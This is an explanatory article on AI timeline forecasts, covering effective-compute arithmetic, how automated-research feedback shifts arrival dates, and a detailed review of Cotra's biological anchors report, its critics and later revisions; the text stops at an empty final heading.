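# AI arrival dates from forecasting models without automated-research feedback

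## What a timeline model without research feedback leaves out

AI timeline models are quantitative forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most project measurable trends, such as the computation used in training or the length of task that AI systems can finish. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and if they speed that work up, more capable systems arrive sooner and speed it up further. Some models include this loop, which is called research feedback. Others project progress at rates that no AI inside the model can change, and their arrival dates are called baseline dates. Adding research feedback to the same model normally gives an earlier date for the same milestone. The feedback effect is the baseline date minus the date with feedback.

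The feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, already exists to some degree. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A model without feedback therefore omits a real effect, but it is still useful because the strength of the loop is very uncertain, and a forecast without it shows how much an early date depends on it.

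### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on an influential forecast. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so growth of 10x a year is one order of magnitude a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5x a year.

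Developers also learn to reach a given level of performance with less computation each year, which is called algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed halves roughly every eight months, a little under a 3x improvement a year. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

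This is the less certain of the two quantities. For the main phase of training, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5x a year at small scale to 3x a year. The two they collect for the whole development process are 3.5x and 10x a year. A single yearly rate also averages over progress that is uneven across time and model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the move from an older kind of network (the LSTM) to the Transformer. The gains were also much smaller for small models than for large ones.

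Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. As an illustration, Davidson (2023) says in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* that one FLOP spent with 2025 methods might be worth ten spent with 2020 methods. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly factors: 1.5x for cheaper hardware, 2.5x for larger investment and 3x for better algorithms. They round the product down to 10x, or one order of magnitude of effective compute a year.

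### From effective compute to a date

Write C(t) for training compute at time t and A(t) for algorithmic efficiency relative to the reference year. Then

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

is effective compute. The modeller picks a required level E*, the effective compute at which the milestone becomes reachable, and the arrival date is the first time at which E(t) reaches E*. If both factors grow at constant rates, the calculation is a division:

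years to arrival = gap ÷ (c + a)

where the gap is the number of orders of magnitude between today's E and E*, and c and a are the orders of magnitude that compute and algorithms add each year. Growth rates multiply in ordinary numbers and add in orders of magnitude.

E* depends on the milestone, and forecasters use several. One is transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A narrower one is the automated coder, meaning AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than lose AI for coding. Forecast dates for these two milestones can be years apart for reasons unrelated to research feedback, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of feedback.

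Research feedback enters through A. In a baseline model the modeller sets the growth of A from outside, as a constant or a schedule, and whatever happens to E during the run leaves it alone. With feedback, the growth of A depends on E. A compact version comes from the AI evaluation group METR. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the rate of improvement is, with the symbols adapted to those above,

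dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

Here L is human research labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and α, ζ and β are constants. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when f reaches one half, the same staff can put twice as much labour into each remaining task. The share f also rises with C × A along an S-shaped curve, which creates a feedback loop. Holding f constant removes this feedback, although A still grows.

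The constant β represents ideas getting harder to find. When it is above zero, the percentage growth of A slows as A rises, unless research effort rises too. A's growth therefore depends on its own past level, which is a kind of loop, but Cunningham and colleagues model this separately from what they call the core feedback loop, in which algorithms improve AI capabilities, which in turn improve algorithms. Only the path through AI capabilities is research feedback, so a model can explain algorithmic progress in some detail without including research feedback. For example, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) let A grow in response to the compute that companies use for experiments, with no contribution from AI labour.

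AI can also speed up its own improvement through revenue, because better systems earn more money to buy chips. This loop increases compute (C) and is separate from research feedback. A baseline that extends recent compute growth implicitly includes whatever part of that growth AI revenue has already funded.

### Three kinds of baseline

Forecasters arrive at a baseline date by different routes, and the resulting dates do not all mean the same thing.

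The most literal use of the formula is a threshold model with growth rates set outside the model. The best-known example is the 2020 biological anchors report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave a median date near 2050 for transformative AI. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress, so that forecasters can use a measurable quantity to estimate when such AI will arrive. Cotra derived E* from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and spread it over a wide range of values. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that algorithms and hardware in this framework both improve at steady exponential rates. E* is the weak point because nobody has trained such a system and measured what it required.

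A forecast that extends a trend in calendar time doesn't use E* and often doesn't use compute. The trend is usually in the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which an AI is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The doubling time is how long the frontier time horizon takes to double. Whitfill and colleagues cite METR's finding that the 50% horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. To get a date, the forecaster chooses a target length and counts the doublings needed to reach it. A sixteenfold increase takes four doublings, or 28 months at that pace. Because the method doesn't model what causes the trend, it can't predict what would happen if compute growth slowed. If AI assistance sped up research during the years used to fit the trend, the extension already includes that feedback and leaves out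 only any further strengthening of it.

The remaining kind is a feedback model run without its feedback loop. Davidson modeled AI gradually taking over tasks in software and hardware research, and compared human investment alone with a version that added this automation. With human investment alone, it took about 12 years to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Adding automation shortened this to about 5 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that whether such a model predicts a gradual or sudden transition depends largely on the assumed speed of automation, which is disputed.

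The best of these baselines for measuring a feedback effect is a model with its feedback loop switched off, because everything else can stay the same. Comparing Cotra's date with one from someone else's feedback model mixes the effect of the loop with differences in E*, spending and the milestone. In METR's equation, one could switch the loop off by setting f to zero, which removes all AI help, or by freezing f at its present value, which keeps today's help but blocks any more. The choice matters because METR put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, equivalent to multiplying research labour by 1.33 to 2. Freezing f gives an earlier baseline date and therefore a smaller feedback effect.

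### Superexponential growth without feedback

Research feedback can produce superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing and the curve reaches infinity in finite time. A forecaster can also simply assume superexponential growth, so a forecast that bends upward does not necessarily include research feedback.

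Suppose the time horizon first doubles in seven months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings then approaches 70 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. With a constant doubling time of seven months, the horizon would double ten times in those 70 months, growing by a factor of about a thousand. Neither calculation includes AI doing research. The usual argument for shrinking doubling times is that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so a curve that leads to such an AI must turn sharply upward at some point.

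METR's note examines the AI Futures Model, a much more detailed forecasting model with 33 parameters, and reports that the parameter for superexponential growth of the time horizon could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Someone who compared a superexponential forecast with research feedback to an exponential forecast without it could therefore attribute to the feedback a difference in dates that comes from the growth assumption.

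Feedback can also be present without superexponential growth. In METR's simpler model, automation accelerates research, but algorithmic efficiency grows subexponentially, though very fast, because ideas get harder to find and some tasks always remain for people. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback must be to sustain an acceleration with no growth in human labour or compute. By their rough calculation, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and the figure since the launch of coding agents has been around 9%, though rising. Feedback below that threshold still moves the arrival date.

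### A worked example

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives recent growth rates of 3.6x a year for compute and 3.0x a year for algorithmic efficiency. These equal 0.556 and 0.477 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.033 together. If these rates continue and the gap to E* is 6 orders of magnitude, the baseline wait is 6 ÷ 1.033, or about 5.8 years.

If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress and nothing else changes, efficiency gains twice as many orders of magnitude a year, so it grows 9x a year rather than 3x. The sum becomes 0.556 + 0.954 = 1.510, and the wait falls to about 4.0 years, a feedback effect of 1.8 years. For simplicity, the example holds the speedup constant from the first day.

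| Pace of algorithmic progress | Orders of magnitude of effective compute a year | Wait in years | Feedback effect in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.03 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Doubled | 1.51 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Tripled | 1.99 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Five times as fast | 2.94 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Doubling the pace of research shortens the wait by less than half, because research supplies less than half of the growth. Compute supplies the rest, and chips and data centres arrive on the same schedule even if algorithms improve faster. Algorithmic progress would have to run about 3.2 times as fast to halve the wait.

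Doubling the pace of research is itself difficult. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers at AI companies, and research as a whole speeds up by less. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, then in a standard economic model an eightfold coding uplift raises the researcher's output 2.8-fold. (Kwa's own central estimate is nearer 2.5, since some of the extra code is padding or barely useful.) Experiments also need compute, and the supply of compute does not grow just because researchers work faster. On one estimate that Kwa cites, the 2.8-fold gain raises the overall pace of research only 1.77-fold. At that pace, the wait in the example above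 would be 4.3 years.

A constant speedup is also unrealistic, because AI systems help more with research as they improve. If the doubling begins only after three years, feedback removes 0.9 years from the wait instead of the 1.8 in the table, leaving 4.9 years. But a speedup that keeps growing past a factor of two could remove more than 1.8 years.

The growth rates set outside the model are as open to doubt as the feedback loop. Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 3.0x to 10x a year, the highest of the collected estimates, shortens the wait to 3.9 years without any feedback, slightly less than the wait at the doubled pace. A rate that researchers measure in 2026 also partly reflects work that AI has already sped up.

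## How biological anchors produced a median near 2050

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated E*, the effective compute required, by asking how much computation went into producing the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. Estimates range from about 10^24 FLOP, which one person's brain performs between birth and age 32, to about 10^41 FLOP, which all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Much of Cotra's report spreads probability over that range, and the rest projects when somebody could afford each amount.

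The milestone is transformative AI in the form of a single trained model, run in many copies. Cotra pictured economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. She posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong in September 2020 and warned that it might contain errors.

### The size of the model

The first input is the brain's processing speed. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the FLOP per second needed to match the brain. For a sense of scale, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 firings per second. The number of FLOP equivalent to one firing is uncertain by a few orders of magnitude. Cotra's central value for the whole brain was 10^15 FLOP per second.

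She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The factor of ten is a judgement call. Human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural equivalents. An informal comparison by Paul Christiano, who advised on the report, put the gap in energy use at one to three orders of magnitude. But evolution also optimised the brain for many skills that an economically useful model would not need.

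Cotra estimated the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, from the processing speed. Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she guessed that a model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. Her central estimate was 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

### Training data and the horizon

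Larger models need more training data. The report combines the pieces as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points it must learn from. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so data needs grow a little more slowly than model size. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, that is about a second. For one learning to run a company it could be years, and every data point then costs years of simulated thinking.

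Cotra tried the formula on a modest goal, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour. Training it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. Since nobody had reason to spend that much on it, she concluded that the lack of such models in 2020 was little evidence about whether the approach could work.

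Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. The argument for a long horizon is that training a model to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do might require feedback over months or years. A model would probably need that efficiency to transform the economy, and machines learned far more slowly. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players need a few years. Natural selection seems to have produced efficient learning through differences in how animals fared over whole lifetimes, so a training process might need similarly long feedback to produce it.

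There were also reasons to expect a much shorter horizon. Human overseers can reward behaviour that looks promising without waiting to see how it turns out. Long reasoning breaks into short steps, which a model can learn one at a time. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, though a match lasts around twenty. The average also depends heavily on the mix of horizons in training. In one simple model in the report, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

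Cotra split the neural network anchor into three versions by horizon length. The short version covers horizons from one second to 17 minutes, the medium version from there to about 12 days, and the long version from 12 days to 32 years. Their middle values are roughly half a minute, nine hours and one year. With training compute of around 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon, the median requirements were 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP.

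### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor is based on the assumption that machines could learn about as efficiently as a child. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because existing systems needed far more data than a person ever sees. She also thought so little computation was unlikely to be enough. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and if a few times that amount of computation could produce transformative AI, some company would presumably have done it. She ruled out every requirement below 10^23 FLOP, discounted those up to 10^27, and ended with a median of 10^28. The same adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and very little of the others'.

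The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the same 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but has only about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might do likewise. With a horizon of one to 32 years, the median training requirement is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such an architecture. As evidence, she noted that mouse genomes are about the same size as ours. If genome size set the cost, a mouse-like model that learns video games would have cost a little over $2 million to train, and several groups had tried to build fast learners without getting that far.

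The evolution anchor assumes that training is no more efficient than natural selection. Nervous systems appeared about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode worm, performing 10^4 FLOP per second, with 10^21 such animals alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP since nervous systems appeared. She saw ways to use less computation than evolution did, such as smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness, but did not lower the figure because she might also have left out some necessary computation, such as simulating the DNA of very simple animals.

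### Weights and prices

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor describes the least computation that would work with 2020 methods. She regarded the long-horizon network as a cautious default and gave an 80% probability that its computation or less would be enough. She gave the medium-horizon network the largest weight because she expected some mix of shortcuts to reduce the horizon from months to hours or days. She reserved 10% for the chance that even evolution's 10^41 FLOP would not be enough, and assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive this century.

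These figures are for 2020 technology. Three trends then reduce the computation required or make it easier to buy. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives the assumptions behind these trends.

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress halves the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower pace because researchers had optimised directly for that benchmark and could not do the same for a transformative model that did not yet exist. Her estimate of this pace later proved to be the least accurate of the model's inputs. She also capped the total gain at between two and five orders of magnitude.

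Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by about six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a ceiling she based on national projects such as Apollo and the Manhattan Project.

The table gives the inputs for each anchor. The last column shows the crossing date calculated from those inputs, assuming that every trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its cap. In Cotra's spreadsheet the trends level off gradually, so the later crossings come even later.

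| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2020, FLOP | Halving time, years | Cap on algorithmic gain | Median becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 | 100x | late 2020s |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 | 100x | mid-2030s |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 | 1,000x | early 2040s |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 | 1,000x | mid-2040s |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 | 10,000x | early 2060s |
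| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 | 100,000x | late 2070s |
| None of these | 10% | above 10^41 | – | – | not this century |

### From inputs to a probability for each year

With C(t) for the computation that the largest budget can buy in year t, and A_i(t) for the algorithmic gain under anchor i since 2020, the probability that a transformative model is affordable by year t is

P(t) = Σ w_i × F_i(C(t) × A_i(t))

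Here w_i is the weight on anchor i, and F_i(x) is the chance, if that anchor is right, that x FLOP would have been enough with 2020 methods. This is the threshold calculation from the previous section with a distribution for E* instead of a single value.

A dollar buys about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and ten halvings of the price raise that to 4 × 10^20 by 2050. Spending is at its ceiling by then, about $500 billion for the United States, so C(2050) is about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Under the medium-horizon anchor, algorithmic progress has reached its full factor of 1,000, so the largest run is worth 2 × 10^35 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, about seven times the median requirement of 3 × 10^34. Under the long-horizon anchor, the run is worth 2 × 10^36 FLOP, a fiftieth of that anchor's median requirement.

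By the mid-2040s, the largest budget covers the median compute requirement of anchors that together hold 65% of the weight. The overall probability reaches one half some years later, because meeting an anchor's median gives only even odds that the anchor's requirement has been met. Affordable compute grows by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year until the early 2040s, then by 0.13 once spending can grow no faster than the economy. At the slower rate, each further factor of ten in the requirement takes seven or eight years to cover, which gives the forecast its long tail.

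### The published dates

The model's probability that someone can afford the training run, as Epoch AI tabulates it, is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra's stated median for the arrival of transformative AI, and so the report's forecast, is 2050. Transformative AI could arrive after the training run becomes affordable if data, engineering or regulation caused delays, or before if researchers found a cheaper route than one enormous run. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancel and rounded to 2050, which also avoided suggesting too much precision.

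Accounts also differ on the near-term probability. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives the 2020 result as roughly 15% by 2036. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* cites the report's best-guess version as giving 18% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. This difference is small compared with the spread between Cotra's alternative versions. Her conservative inputs gave 2% by 2036 and a median of 2090, while her aggressive inputs gave 45% by 2036.

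### Why this is a baseline

No term in the formula for P(t) depends on what AI can already do. Even if AI systems were doing half of all algorithm research by 2035, the halving times in the spreadsheet would not change. One of Cotra's examples of a transformative model is an automated scientist that speeds up research and development by much more than ten times. But in the forecast, that acceleration begins only when the transformative model arrives, and earlier AI systems do not bring the date forward.

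In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, lists reasons the biological anchors report might be too conservative. One is that AI short of the milestone could still earn a lot of money or help researchers make computation cheaper and more efficient, making the decisive training run affordable earlier than projected. Davidson later added this feedback loop to the same framework.

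The 2020 report based its estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on 2012 to 2019, when AI did almost nothing to speed up AI research. In that respect, it is a cleaner baseline than any forecast fitted to recent data. Its spending schedule may include some of the feedback from AI revenue to AI investment, but it includes no research feedback.

### Do brains say anything about machines?

The best-known criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, in a 2021 essay called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Evolution produced the brain by blind variation and selection, while engineers work by insight, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why the computation used by one process should indicate how much the other needs. He thought the computation needed depends on what researchers understand at the time, and that a new paradigm would probably make the brain comparison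 irrelevant before anyone could afford the brute-force run.

Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) details the dispute over whether the model accounts for new methods. The natural defense is that the model already includes them as algorithmic progress. In principle, a computer could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, given an enormous amount of computation, so a cleverer Go program only does something already possible with less computation. Alexander answers this with an imaginary Victorian who forecasts space travel from the progress of ships, reasoning that one could always stand a ship on its end and climb it into space, so only better ships are needed.

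The reply is right that a new paradigm shows up as a fall in the computation required, as the switch to the Transformer did. But Cotra's model only lets the requirement halve at a steady rate until the total reduction reaches a cap. Under the medium-horizon anchor, the median requirement can never drop below 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Anyone who expects a single discovery to cut the requirement by more than a factor of 1,000 has reason to reject the date, and the brain comparison doesn't show whether such a discovery is likely.

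Yudkowsky also complained that forecasts of this kind always land about 30 years ahead. He placed the report in a line of brain-based predictions going back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, and said that another would appear two years before the end of the world, still giving a date 30 years away. His essay is a dialogue, and Alexander reproduces the reply Yudkowsky wrote for Open Philanthropy's side, which is that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have given a date around 2050. If so, the forecast date was not getting later with each passing year. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040, only 18 years away.

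### Bounding and pinpointing

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique is aimed at assumptions the report does not make. The report estimates when developers could build transformative AI by training one giant model with brain-like amounts of computation, not whether they will build it that way. He argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that training one giant model by trial and error is a crude method, so if it becomes affordable in some year, a better method should work by then or sooner. On this reading, the estimates are a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI will take, and Yudkowsky's new paradigm would only make the true date earlier. Someone who already expects AI soon for unrelated reasons need not change their mind because of the report.

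The strength of this defence depends on how tight the limit is. The evolution anchor matters most because rerunning evolution is the method most people would accept as sufficient. Its median computing requirement becomes affordable in the late 2070s at the earliest. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the estimate counts the computation in animals' brains but leaves out their environments. A simulation would have to include both, which could add many orders of magnitude to the computation required. Each factor of ten delays the limit by more than seven years, so an addition of that size would push it past 2100. The anchors that require less computation give a tighter limit, but they assume that brain-sized networks trained by current methods would be good enough, which the sceptics deny.

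The bounding argument also changes what the report can be used for, because an upper limit on the arrival date doesn't provide a median such as 2050. Karnofsky, who saw this tension, thought the report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, especially in the horizon length it required. He still kept his own forecast close to Cotra's because he preferred to err on the side of caution.

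### The dependence on hardware

The blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that the result depends on continued growth in hardware, and much less on biology than the title suggests. The inputs support this. If the price of computation stopped falling in 2025, even the budget of 2100 would buy only about 10^30 FLOP, and the median requirement of the medium-horizon anchor would remain unaffordable all century. If the price halved every five years instead of every two and a half, that median would become affordable in the late 2050s instead of the mid-2040s. Raising the medium-horizon requirement tenfold would delay that date by only about half as many years.

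Cotra's hardware price trend stops after about six orders of magnitude, and her conservative version uses less favourable inputs. But *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that, by her own account, she spent most of her time on the 2020 requirements and relatively little on hardware prices, algorithms and spending. Her report therefore devotes well over a dozen pages to horizons and anchors, but gives much less support for the trends used to turn them into dates.

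The forecast erred by being too late, rather than too early as Nostalgebraist worried it might be if the trends failed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective, judges that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and puts the current range of debate between the late 2020s and the 2040s. It also credits the report with foreseeing that scaling up existing methods would drive progress, when many of its critics doubted this. Yudkowsky has so far been right that 2050 was too late, although timelines shortened because of faster growth within the paradigm that Cotra had expected to drive progress.

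## Biological anchors with measured growth rates

Cotra's median near 2050 depends on how much computation a transformative model needs and on how fast computation and algorithms improve. Nobody can check the computation requirement until such a model exists, though by 2025 forecasters had five years of data to compare with her assumed rates of improvement. Using measured rates can make the baseline date more than a decade earlier, but only if one also removes her forecasting model's limit on total algorithmic progress.

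### Cotra's revision to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra published an update that moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her clearest correction to an input was to the price of computation. The report had based its estimate on an older chip, and the next model was two to three times as powerful. It had also used rental prices, but large companies pay two to three times less. Finally, it had assumed that training uses a third of a chip's capacity, when about half had become normal. With these corrections, a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. In her model, a gain of that size brings the date forward by at most seven or eight years.

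Most of her other reasons lower the requirement. Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research work would be enough, and a smaller model might manage that. Such a model might also not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been the main argument for long horizons. She therefore put significant weight on simply scaling up language models to roughly brain size, with a horizon of one second. However, newer scaling results implied that a model of a given size needs more training data, which raises the requirement in a framework that fixes the size first.

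The lower bar counts as transformative because of research feedback. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and automated developers made the field's progress ten times as fast, the wait would shrink to one year. Cotra also thought that AI would probably automate parts of AI research before the milestone, so progress could outpace the fixed trends in her report. Her 2040 date therefore combines a corrected input, a lower requirement and some research feedback, so it is not a baseline date. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra, by then at METR, wrote that her January forecasts for AI software engineering already felt much too conservative.

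### Inputs from superforecasters

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* is a cleaner experiment because it changes the inputs to Cotra's model but keeps her 2020 requirements. The new inputs are the median answers of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-run questions, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters.

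| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (her 2022 figure) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

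With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability that somebody can afford the training run is about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100, and the median moves to about 2090. Spending makes the largest difference, because a budget that doubles every 8.4 years grows about eightfold in 25 years, while one that doubles every 2.5 years grows a thousandfold. Even the most aggressive superforecaster inputs give only 32% by 2050, while Cotra's give a little under half.

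The superforecasters' spending forecast was already too low when the tournament ended. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* (2023) cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022. The 2090 date is therefore better evidence of how sensitive the model is to spending than of a late arrival.

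When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey defined transformative AI by a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. Hadshar reports a median of 2060 for an AI that passes a fixed set of tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The superforecasters seem to have been more sceptical about AI's economic effects than about its abilities.

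### Assumed and measured growth

Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the biological anchors model's growth assumptions with actual growth. It draws on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025), which put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's extension of the model. Most of the corrections also apply to Cotra's original.

According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x a year. Their estimates for spending and the price of computation were close, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for companies also training their models for longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 1.3x a year, while the measured rate was 3.0x.

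In this comparison, 3.6x is both Alexander's figure for the assumed growth of effective compute and the measured growth of raw compute, before any gain from algorithms. Multiplying the measured 3.6x by the 3.0x gain from algorithms gives the total of about 10.7x, allowing for rounding.

The assumed growth rate is also doubtful. Crox puts the assumed growth of effective compute at about 2.5x a year. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 give nearly the same rate, 2.6x: 1.32x from cheaper computation, 1.41x from spending and 1.41x from algorithms under the medium-horizon anchor. A rate of 3.6x or more fits only the years before 2025, when she expected the largest training budget to rise from $20 million to $1 billion. Crox's measured rate, about 12x, is slightly higher than Alexander's because Crox uses growth of 4x to 5x for raw compute.

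Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in orders of magnitude if the forecasters assumed 3.6x, and a little over half if they assumed 2.5x.

### How one study of image classifiers set the rate

Cotra took her rate mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a leading network of 2012, and recorded how much computation that took. The amount halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. Cotra knew of only one other systematic study. It predated most of deep learning, and her adviser Christiano summarised its halving times as 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3.5 years, a gain of 1.2x to 1.4x a year.

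The measured rate of 3.0x a year corresponds to a halving time of seven and a half months. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment to the study's published rate accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3x and 3.0x, and the published rate itself accounts for the rest. Her estimate would still have been far too low if she had used the published rate unchanged.

Alexander attributes the study's low rate to its easy task, matching a network from 2012. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones, such as pushing the frontier. This explanation fits the finding that algorithmic gains are much smaller for small models than for large ones. But it is probably incomplete, because a 2022 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu, also on image classification, found a halving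 time of nine months, or 2.5x a year.

The model used a single number for each growth rate, with no uncertainty, although Cotra had spent the least time on this input. Hobbhahn (2022) argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that this made the model overconfident. A range of rates reaching 3x would have put more probability on early dates. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander considers current in 2026.

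### Twelve orders of magnitude

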